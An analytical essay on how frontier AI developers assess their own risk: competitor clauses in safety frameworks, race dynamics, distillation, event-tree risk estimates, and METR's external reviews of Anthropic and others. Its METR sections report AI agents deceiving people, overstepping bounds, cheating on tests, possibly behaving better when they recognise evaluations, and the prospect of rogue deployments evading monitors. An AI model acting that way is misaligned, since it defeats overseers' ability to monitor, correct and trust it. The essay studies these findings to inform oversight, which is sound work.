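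OpenAI's conditions are the strictest, and its promise to announce the change would at least let outsiders object. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison earlier, when they decide how dangerous a model is, so a model might never cross the threshold and the company might never have a safeguard to relax. Read literally, Meta's definition gives the zero from the two-developer example. If two models could each enable the same attack, it would still happen if either one were unavailable, so neither would be critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

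Anthropic and OpenAI defend their clauses by arguing that strict safeguards achieve little if attackers can use a rival's model instead. The reasoning is sound, but to apply it a company has to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would hardly raise the total risk. Companies find it hard to establish even how capable their own models are. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that required them. Rivals also keep some safeguards secret, so a company can easily underestimate them, and competitive pressure gives it a reason to do so.

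Williams and colleagues recommend further scrutiny of the clauses but do not ask companies to delete them. They say that nobody should accept the approach as best practice without significant analysis and public discussion.

Anthropic has since changed its clause. Its first policy, in 2023, let it loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government. The company broadened the exception in October 2024 and reorganised the whole policy in February 2026. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards that it could lower if rivals did less. It now starts from a lower level and will add stronger safeguards only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. For instance, it moved protection against theft by governments from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry.

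In place of the old exception, Anthropic promised to keep certain existing protections whatever its rivals do. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and the cost is comparable. If a decision to go ahead depends partly on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

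GovAI prefers this arrangement to the old one, partly because the exception gave Anthropic a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The policy still compares Anthropic with its rivals, but it now does so in its main structure, where readers can see the comparison, instead of in an exception.

Google had already narrowed its version in September 2025, when it removed a line from February saying that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It kept the clause on security. The table's wording for the other four companies dates from early 2025, and companies revise these documents often.

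### How safeguards could fall step by step

Suppose attackers always use whichever developer has the weaker safeguards, and the annual risk is 0.15% when A and B are both strict. B trims its safeguards to save money, which raises the risk to 0.2%. B considers 0.05 percentage points a small increase. A is now at a commercial disadvantage and can match B without adding any risk, so it does. B has then lost its advantage, so it trims again.

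After seven rounds the risk is 0.5%. The companies have made 14 decisions, of which seven added 0.05 percentage points each and seven added nothing. None would have looked serious by itself. Williams and colleagues describe how the least responsible company can set the standard for the rest, and how small increases can accumulate unnoticed, especially if nobody monitors the total.

The same rule then makes it hard to bring the risk back down. If B restored its original safeguards, attackers would move to A and the risk would stay at 0.5%. Neither company can measurably lower the risk by tightening its safeguards alone, just as matching its rival added no measurable risk. A rating of industry-wide risk would have revealed the problem from the start, because both companies would have had to report a higher figure in every round.

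OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival would prevent the simplest version of this. If every company followed such a rule correctly, the least protective one could never use it, because it would have no weaker rival. But if A and B each underestimate the other's safeguards, both can believe they are stricter and relax their own.

### Speeding up the field

A leading company affects how soon its rivals have powerful models, although the examples so far have assumed that the developer can't influence the rival's model. No test of the company's own models can measure this effect.

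In February, Anthropic listed several ways it might speed up other developers. Rivals might copy its models' abilities, obtain leaked intellectual property, or work out promising methods by studying what it releases. Its commercial success also draws investment into the industry, and its orders for computing power lead suppliers to build more. thezvi, writing about the August report, adds that companies push harder when they are behind, and thinks this has had a large effect on OpenAI.

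Anthropic admits that strong safeguards on its own models would not prevent risk from rivals' models. Suppose developer A's safeguards are perfect and its models add no direct risk, but its success brings a careless rival to market two years sooner. If the rival raises the annual risk from 0.1% to 0.5%, A's success has added 0.4 percentage points in each of those two years, or 0.8 in all. After that, a yearly comparison would show no effect from A, because the rival would have entered the market by then anyway.

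People disagree about whether accelerating AI progress raises risk overall, and Anthropic gives arguments on both sides. Faster progress leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, less time to improve safeguards, and less time for the public and legislators to respond. But it might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Very advanced AI might arrive sooner, while developers still use roughly today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. It might also arrive before computing hardware is as plentiful as it could be, which would limit how suddenly progress could speed up further.

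The arguments about lost time seem stronger to me than the others only in one respect: they hold whoever is ahead.

 The argument about democracies depends on which countries' companies speed up most, and it weakens if foreign developers can copy American models.

### Copying a model through its answers

Developers can train a model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. Anthropic, as quoted by thezvi, defines a distillation attack as systematically extracting a model's outputs without permission, while evading controls such as regional restrictions, to train a separate model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If the copier then publishes the weights, nobody can control who uses them.

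According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company counts an attempt to copy a model as successful only if the attacker obtains roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the copy improves noticeably at agentic tasks in coding, hacking or biology. Anthropic's main defence is to hide the text that would be most useful for training a copy. It shows users summaries of the model's reasoning, and has a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, shorten many of the notes that the main model writes between tool calls.

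To test this, Anthropic trained other models on transcripts from real use and measured how much they improved. The defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. On 15 July the defences for notes between tool uses covered only Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. The defences also mean that honest customers see less of how the model reached its answer.

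Distillation can make marginal risk misleading. Suppose only A's model can help with an attack, so A adds 0.4 points to the risk. B then trains a copy on A's outputs. Attackers can now use either model, so A's marginal risk falls to zero although nobody is safer. To avoid rewarding A for being copied, an assessor would have to compare the present with a world in which A had never released its model. That comparison is fairer, but the assessor would have to guess what B would have achieved without A's model.

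A developer can limit copying by keeping a model to itself, as Anthropic is doing with Model 2. But Axios reports that Anthropic isn't slowing development overall. Keeping Model 2 private doesn't stop the company from using it to build the next model faster, or rivals from racing to catch up.

### Does a careful company make the industry safer?

Anthropic weighs these harms against the good it believes it can do as a leading developer. In February, it said it could direct AI towards especially useful work, such as biology research and discounted services for non-profits. It also said it could develop safety methods, make them cheap enough for a competitive company to use, and share them with others. Finally, it said it could inform the public and advise governments with more credibility than it would otherwise have.

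Anthropic's examples include published methods for training and testing models, filters against weapons misuse, research on how models might deceive people, and support for California's SB 53. It argues that it could not have made safety methods practical without running a leading AI company, because outsiders would only be theorising about what such a company can afford. This is convincing for the cost of a safeguard in a heavily used product, but less so for advice to governments or basic safety research, which universities and non-profits also provide.

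Anthropic based the favourable cost-benefit verdict in its February report on these benefits. In the full conclusion it called acceleration a "difficult-to-analyze caveat", but it omitted the caveat when it repeated the verdict in the opening summary, which is the part most people will read. It also said that its argument might have to rely more on the benefits if the risks rose.

According to thezvi, Anthropic pointed in August to newer examples, such as delaying the general release of Mythos-class models and refusing to let its models be used for certain kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons. thezvi sees some merit in several of these claims, but thinks they fall far short of what people had hoped for from Anthropic.

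Anthropic argues in part that others would build powerful AI anyway. The usual objection is that any company could say this. In the two-developer example, A and B can each say it about the other, and both are right, yet the risk would be 0.1% instead of 0.5% if neither existed. If this argument were enough to justify entering the industry, it would justify every new entrant after the first.

Anthropic's case therefore depends on the claim that it is more careful than its competitors and that its care leads others to be more careful. Every company can believe it is more careful than its rivals, but they can't all be right. There is some evidence that Anthropic influences others. GovAI notes that eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first, and that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the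 same influence could spread weaker rules, which is why GovAI worried about how others would respond to the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's framework.

Even if a careful newcomer leads its rivals to improve their safeguards, the benefit might not outweigh the harm of speeding them up. Suppose that without the newcomer, the annual risk would be 0.1% for two years and 0.5% after that. The newcomer's example improves everyone's safeguards, which lowers the later risk to 0.4%, but its success also makes that risk start two years earlier. The newcomer therefore adds 0.3 percentage points of risk in each of the first two years and then reduces the risk by 0.1 points a year, so offsetting the harm takes another six years. If it had sped up its rivals by only six months, offsetting the harm would have taken a year and a half.

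The assessment of a developer's overall risk could go either way depending on how much the developer speeds up its rivals, which Anthropic says is inherently difficult to quantify. A low risk rating for the developer's own models can't settle that assessment. Anthropic does not specify in its cost-benefit discussion what level of risk would outweigh the benefits, although it says it would not preserve its position at all costs.

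GovAI accepts that no company can solve the problem alone, and argues that Anthropic should therefore push harder for regulation than it has. Anthropic has supported several state laws and opposed a federal attempt to override such laws. A binding minimum standard would especially help with the two-developer problem, because developer A could no longer justify weak safeguards by pointing to developer B's.

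## Can the overall risk be given as a number?

A developer-wide assessment involves many quantities that nobody can measure well, such as how much the developer speeds up its rivals. Anthropic deals with this by rating its risks in words. Nuclear and aviation engineers put numbers on disasters that are also very rare. Researchers have begun to do the same for a few narrow routes from AI to catastrophe, though the high end of an estimate can be 80 times the low end. Estimating the risk from everything a developer does would require much more, and no leading developer seems to have published such a figure.

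A figure for a developer's overall risk needs a list of scenarios, a probability for each over a stated period, an estimate of the harm if it happens, and a rule for combining the results. The simplest rule gives the expected harm:

expected harm = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*h*ₙ

Here *p* is the probability of a scenario in a given year and *h* is its average harm. Expected harm is easy to weigh against benefits, but it treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths the same as the certainty of 1,000 deaths. Anyone worried mainly about catastrophes will also want to know the probability that harm exceeds some threshold. That probability could be very different for the 50 deaths or injuries in California's law and for the tens of thousands of deaths that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind.

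### An event tree for one kind of misuse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a reactor losing its coolant, and branches wherever a safety system or an operator might succeed or fail. The analyst gives each branch a probability and multiplies the probabilities along each path. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

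An event tree for the misuse of one developer's models might start with people who attempt a mass-casualty attack. All the figures here are invented.

| Step | Estimate | Result so far, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts worldwide each year | 10 | 10 attempts |
| Share of attackers who seek help from the developer's models | 30% | 3 attempts |
| Share of those who get past the safeguards | 10% | 0.3 attempts |
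| Added chance of success from the help | 1 percentage point | 0.003 extra successful attacks |
| Average deaths in a successful attack | 10,000 | 30 expected deaths |

On these figures the developer adds one successful attack every 333 years on average.

Each line is easy to get wrong. The share of people who get past the safeguards will be higher than the filters' failure rate for a single request, because a determined person can try many times. If the developer wants its marginal risk, the added chance of success should exclude whatever the attacker could have achieved with a library or a rival's model. Some people might attempt an attack only because the model exists, and the tree omits them unless the analyst raises the number of attempts.

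### How errors and failures combine

Suppose each of the first four estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If all four errors were in the same direction, the answer would be wrong by a factor of 3⁴, or 81. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, the typical combined error grows with the square root of the number of factors. Four factors therefore give twice the error of one on that scale, so the product is uncertain by a factor of about 3², or 9.

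The developer's contribution could then be anywhere from one extra attack in 3,000 years to one in 37 years. If all four errors were in the same direction, perhaps because the model is far more useful to attackers than the analyst believed, the range would be from one in 27,000 years to one in four years.

The average of such a range is also well above its middle, because a risk nine times higher than the middle estimate raises the average more than a risk nine times lower reduces it. If there is a 90% chance that the true risk is within a factor of nine of the middle estimate, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 2.4 times the middle estimate. A company that reported only the middle estimate would leave out more than half of the expected risk.

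Dependence matters even more for safeguards. Suppose a filter and a monitor each miss 1% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both miss the same attack 0.01% of the time. If the same attacks defeat both, they fail together 1% of the time and the monitor adds no protection. Even if only a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a common cause, the two fail together about 0.11% of the time, 11 times the independent rate. The setting that turned off both blocking and logging on Anthropic's contractor platforms was one such common cause.

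Overlap between pathways to catastrophe affects the total much less than faults shared by safeguards do. If two pathways each have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is 2% if they never happen together, 1.99% if they are independent, and 1% if they always happen together. Misjudging the overlap therefore changes the total by at most a factor of two, compared with a factor of 100 for the two safeguards. With eight such pathways, the number in Anthropic's argument about misalignment, the total would lie between 1% and 8%. An assessor with limited time should probably use it to look for faults that the safeguards share.

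Most current risk models assume that risk factors are independent. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, think this is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at one step of a cyberattack is likely to be good at the others. But modelling the connections takes a lot of work, because five factors have 10 pairs and ten factors have 45. In some cases the analyst would have to guess so many new quantities that the answer would become less certain.

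### Methods from other industries

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten techniques from industries such as finance, aviation and nuclear power. A bow tie diagram shows an unwanted event in the middle, with its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the safeguards that might interrupt each connection. A risk matrix sorts dangers by likelihood and severity so that managers can decide which to deal with. In the Delphi technique, experts make forecasts separately, compare them, and revise them.

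Koessler and Schuett warned that techniques such as fault trees and event trees would not be enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI. They suspected that such trees were too simple by themselves, because an AI catastrophe would involve political and economic events as well as broken components.

Two years later, Wisakanto and colleagues tried to adapt the nuclear approach in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Probabilistic risk assessment covers methods for working out how a system could fail, how likely each failure is and how bad it would be. Unlike a reactor, a general-purpose AI model doesn't have known parts with known failure rates, so Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors search systematically through a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access, and trace how each could lead to harm. The assessors then place the result in a band and write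 down their assumptions, instead of calculating a single probability from past failures.

### Turning test scores into risk estimates

A capability test doesn't directly supply any of the figures in an event tree, so someone has to estimate them from the test results. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which experts looked at which problems a model could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and used this to estimate the chance of success at a step in an attack.

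In December, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) published a much larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable governments. In each model they multiplied together the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They estimated these figures for a world without AI and for attackers with unrestricted use of an AI model that could solve particular test problems.

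Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached estimated the effect of AI on one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again. This scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they instructed to play five different experts. A computer program then repeatedly drew random values from the ranges and multiplied them to produce a distribution of annual damage.

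The AI models of the time raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing, but it fell in the other two. It fell partly because Claude predicted that AI tools would sometimes hinder attackers. The researchers also traced the fall to Claude's ranges being narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which is an effect of the method rather than of AI on cybercrime.

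The researchers also had Claude make estimates for the ransomware scenario, to compare with those of the human experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of theirs on average. Its estimates of quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. Multiplying the estimates together could make the experts' figure for the increase in total risk more than ten times Claude's. The experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same estimate however hard the test problem was.

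Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They left out safeguards, reasoning that determined attackers could get around them, and most of what defenders might do in response, though both would matter to a developer. They also admit that nine narrow scenarios don't add up to the total risk from cyberattacks. Their work is probably more useful for finding the steps where AI helps attackers most.

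Jackson and colleagues also warn that the estimates come from Claude, the same kind of system whose danger is in question, and that more capable models might bias the estimates.

### Estimates for biological weapons

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) built an event tree for epidemics that individuals or very small groups start on purpose. Its six parameters range from the number of people at various levels of training to the number of deaths if an epidemic takes off. He put the present probability of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year. He estimated that this would rise to about 1%, without added safeguards, if AI enabled a further 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work and also helped with planning. That increase would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year.

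His 90% range for the higher probability runs from 0.15% to about 13%. The top is 85 times the bottom, close to the 81-fold range produced by a ninefold error in either direction in the invented example. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) reviewed his work and made their own estimates. Their median probabilities were 0.1% at present and 0.6% with the more capable AI.

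*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a larger survey, of 46 experts and 22 general forecasters. They estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

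Righetti, his reviewers and the surveyed experts all expected a five- to sevenfold increase, although they were considering somewhat different events and abilities. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the Forecasting Research Institute also helped to run Righetti's survey and they were all probably relying on much the same evidence. FAS (2026), an American science policy group, reports experts' concern that even a credible baseline is hard to establish, because biological data vary and laboratory work depends on unwritten skills.

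Researchers can occasionally check such forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared predictions with the results of a mid-2025 randomised trial of how much AI models help people with laboratory work. The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts in biosecurity or virology, which casts some doubt on any method that relies on specialists. After the superforecasters and experts saw the results and one another's forecasts, they agreed much more closely about the chance of an outbreak.

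But the trial tested only one step. The forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in the laboratory, this would correspond to only a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak. By their estimate, a developer that treated its laboratory results as a measure of risk would overstate the increase.

### Pricing disasters that have never happened

An event tree covers only scenarios that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have already happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has. To shrink the last group, it proposes that one team write detailed stories of possible disasters and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. The paper argues for keeping the two jobs independent, which seems wise because people who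 have just written a gripping story are badly placed to judge how likely it is.

They use a standard model from insurance, in which the total loss over *t* years is the sum of the losses from however many events occur:

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_N(*t*)

*N*(*t*) is the random number of events, and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. If events happen *r* times a year on average and the average loss is *m*, the expected loss over *t* years is *r* × *m* × *t*. In the invented event tree, with 0.003 extra attacks a year and 10,000 deaths in each, the expected loss over a decade is 300 deaths. An analyst can't use the formula without some idea of what the events are. Writing more scenarios helps, but nobody can tell how many are still missing.

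The US government already runs part of such a routine for terrorism. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggest copying the annual "data call" of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Each year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and all but the smallest insurers have to work out what it would cost them. The 2026 scenario combines a plane crashing into data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Estimated losses from another scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, came to more than $240 billion. The programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

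For AI, this would supply only some of the figures an assessor needs. In the data call, insurers estimate what an attack would cost but not how likely it is. Somebody would still have to estimate that likelihood, and then how much of it to attribute to each developer.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe could be much larger than a terrorist attack and could set off others. But they argue that many of the losses would resemble ones insurers already estimate, and that in 2001 people thought terrorism was uninsurable too. In a public comment on cyber insurance, the Washington research institute FDD (2026) raises a different problem. The terrorism programme revived cover that insurers had stopped offering, whereas cyber insurance already has a market, and losses can accumulate across it. AI seems closer to cyber in this respect, since one fault in a popular model could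 affect thousands of customers on the same day.

An actual insurance premium would be better evidence than a data call, because an insurer that guessed too low would lose money. But EconoFact, an economics website, notes that insurers lack reliable data for predicting large AI losses. If a policy limits payouts, its premium also reflects only the harm up to that limit, and most of the harm in a catastrophe would be above it.

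### Numbers or words?

Even a figure wrong by a factor of nine can help a developer spend its money well. In the invented event tree, a better filter that halved the share of attackers who get through would halve the expected deaths, whether the true total was 3, 30 or 270. If the same money could instead reduce the average harm by 10%, the filter would still reduce expected deaths by five times as much in every case. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about risk models, which can give different totals for the damage and still rank the possible safeguards in the same order.

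Numbers also make disagreements easier to find. Two directors might both call a risk "low" when one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 10,000. If each of them filled in an event tree, they would soon see which estimates they disagreed on. Murray and colleagues published their figures partly so that experts could find their disagreements this way. A board that is told the risk is 0.3% one year and 0.6% the next can also ask what changed.

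The case for numbers is weaker when a regulator or a company wants to set a limit. A limit calls for a cautious estimate, but these methods tend to underestimate the risk. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues observed that a model covering only some of the scenarios may give only a lower bound. Suppose the limit is 1% a year and the company estimates its risk at 0.3%, give or take a factor of nine. The best guess is within the limit, but the top of the range is 2.7%, even without counting the missing scenarios.

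The company would probably also choose most of the inputs. If it lowered each of the four estimates behind that probability by a third, the probability would fall by 80%. The estimates are so uncertain that a reviewer could hardly call those changes unreasonable.

Experience would also be slow to correct the figure. Analysts can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but there are no records of AI catastrophes. If the true rate were 0.003 attacks a year, there would be a 97% chance of a decade without one. If the rate were nine times as high, the chance would still be 76%. Ten years without an attack would therefore do little to show which rate was right, yet a figure like 0.3% looks like a measurement. Participants in the workshop feared that a more detailed model could make this worse, because it would look more accurate while depending on more guesses.

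Ratings in words avoid this false precision and let a company include worries that don't fit into an event tree. Anthropic could raise its misalignment rating after the summer's incidents because it had become less sure of its own argument, without calculating how much each probability had changed.

But verbal ratings commit a company to very little if they have no numerical ranges attached. When a rating moves from "very low" to "low", readers can tell that it rose but not by how much. Unless the company names a period, they also don't know whether the rating refers to the next six months or the next ten years.

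The published word "low" could describe very different levels of overall risk. If it means up to 1% a year for each of Anthropic's four threats, and the threats are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years could be as high as a third, which most people would find unacceptable. If it means up to 0.01% a year, the chance is at most 0.4%, which many might tolerate.

Some of the smaller claims behind a rating can be numerical even if the rating isn't, and evidence can contradict a number more clearly than it can contradict the word "low". For example, in February Anthropic made a numerical assumption about how often attackers would have a powerful way past its filters, and the gap on the contractors' platforms contradicted it.

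A company could also keep verbal ratings such as "low" and publish a numerical range for each. It might define "very low" as less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills more than 10,000 people, and "low" as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. With ranges that wide, the company wouldn't be claiming more precision than anyone has. If new evidence suggested a chance of 1 in 500, the company would have to stop calling the risk "low" or openly change the definition.

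## Can outsiders check a developer's verdict on its own risk?

A company that defined "low" as a numerical range would still decide for itself whether its risk fell within that range. Most of what an outsider would need to dispute that judgment is inside the company, including the unreleased models, the records of what agents did last month, and the staff who know which filters are on. Outsiders who are given access can see some of this, but on terms the company has agreed to. No one needs permission to grade companies on what they publish, but those grades mostly measure something other than risk.

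### Four companies let METR in

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. They also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how the pace of progress was changing. METR wrote a private report for each company. After each company approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

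METR examined one danger, which it calls a rogue deployment. This is a set of AI agents running by themselves without any human's knowledge or permission, and it closely matches one of the eight pathways in Anthropic's argument about misalignment. METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

To judge whether agents had the means for a rogue deployment, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also drew on what the companies disclosed about their internal use of agents. The agents were doing a significant amount of the companies' engineering. On tasks where people can easily check progress, such as finding security flaws or speeding up a program, agents finished projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly worse at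 strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. A rogue deployment would need those skills most once people started looking for it.

To assess motive, METR collected incidents from system cards, from companies' private disclosures and from its own tests, where agents sometimes cheated. It plotted each incident by how far the agent had knowingly overstepped what the user wanted and how much the agent had done to avoid detection. METR also considered what the companies' training methods rewarded, but put little weight on staged demonstrations of misalignment. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds to finish or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The attack on Hugging Face, less than two months after METR published these findings,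 fits them well, since the agents were apparently trying to understand how a test was scored.

The most reassuring evidence concerned the models' opportunity to act undetected. The most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so anyone reading that reasoning has a good chance of noticing a plot. METR based this finding partly on information about the models' architecture, which rules out long chains of reasoning that a model never writes down, and partly on how the models did on four benchmarks without written reasoning. The companies also stated that they hadn't intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. They could still have done so by accident, and Anthropic has found several such accidents in its own training. The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied, and METR found that they could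 fail against a skilled person. METR (2026) announced in October that a similar exercise at OpenAI had revealed new weaknesses. METR thought current models would find it very hard to exploit such weaknesses.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

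The reassuring half of this conclusion depends on a company deciding to investigate. OpenAI's staff didn't escalate the warning signs they saw in May, and Anthropic overlooked break-ins by its models. METR's finding about what a company could stop may well have been right for both companies, but neither had started investigating.

The assessment also covered much less than a developer's overall risk. METR did not examine how criminals might misuse the models, how customers used them, or how the companies sped up their rivals. It had no inside information from developers that didn't take part, such as xAI or DeepSeek. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its newest publications up to 5 November did not include a second report.

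### What the companies could hold back

The four companies had no right to approve the public report. METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but the companies could still limit what readers learned. Any company could leave the pilot silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR also let companies remove or anonymise non-public facts about themselves, and mentioned a cut only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies had some interesting supporting details removed without a note. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

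METR is unusually open about how its dependence on good working relationships with the companies affected the pilot's design and its own decisions along the way. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, so readers can't tell which had the weakest controls.

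Letting companies withdraw silently is probably the most serious of these concessions. A company with alarming results would have had the strongest reason to leave, and no outsider would have known it had taken part. Readers therefore can't treat the four completed assessments as a fair sample of the companies that might have started one. But METR could not force any company to participate, and one that feared public embarrassment could have refused at the outset. METR stands by its conclusions, but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability and wants clearer disclosure standards next time.

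### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

By May 2026, METR had also published three reviews of risk assessments that Anthropic wrote about itself. It agreed with Anthropic's overall rating each time, but in the most recent review it found that Anthropic's evidence didn't justify the rating.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, which rated the risk "very low". According to the review, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer show what it couldn't do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

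The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Fifteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answers as fifteen who thought it was 1%, yet only the second group's opinion would support a rating of "very low". METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but five had at first chosen a higher answer than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question again, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no". METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, though it had only summaries of them. Even without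 pressure, the method could bias the result. If some people misread the question in each direction, following up only on the worrying answers corrects only the mistakes that made the model look more capable.

The survey's wording may also have biased people towards reassuring answers. One heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR's own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity have also made it sceptical that people judge such effects accurately.

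METR's other objections would have applied even if the survey had been perfect. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress enormously before it reached that point, for example by doing all the engineering, running every experiment and analysing the results while people still chose the direction. Anthropic also treated the automation of AI research as an early warning of automation in other sciences. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted Anthropic to argue for it.

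METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model substantially automating any dangerous field of science. This outside evidence seems fairly good, since people would probably notice a model that could replace a research team.

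Anthropic had two weeks to respond to a draft before METR sent it two final versions. One addressed the report as it stood, and the other assumed Anthropic would correct its account of the missing answer. In the second version, METR dropped its complaint about how Anthropic had presented the evidence but kept its significant objections to the reasoning. By August, Anthropic also had its CoBench test, which depends much less on employees' opinions.

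The review of the February rating took a little over two months, from 6 March to 8 May. By the time METR published it, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that the review explicitly did not cover. Readers therefore had no independent opinion on the model that mattered most by then.

METR judged the reports on sabotage more favourably. In its March review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) found the evidence generally clear and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found the reasoning weak in several places. Its main worry was that Opus 4.6 might have behaved better in Anthropic's alignment assessment because it recognised the tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

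METR wrote that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. That evidence was weaker than it looked, because Anthropic had not yet discovered the January break-in by an early version of the same model. METR's statement was still correct, since the break-in happened in a test rather than in public use, but the strength of such evidence depends on how well the company searches for incidents.

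### How much METR could verify

METR's earliest review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), best shows what outsiders can achieve by asking questions. It lists the assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that nobody had penalised the model during training for writing about deception in its reasoning. Another was that METR knew about every special tool or technique that could bring out more of the model's ability.

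Anthropic at first said that training had put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. If METR had not asked, Anthropic might have published an argument based on a mistaken belief about its own training.

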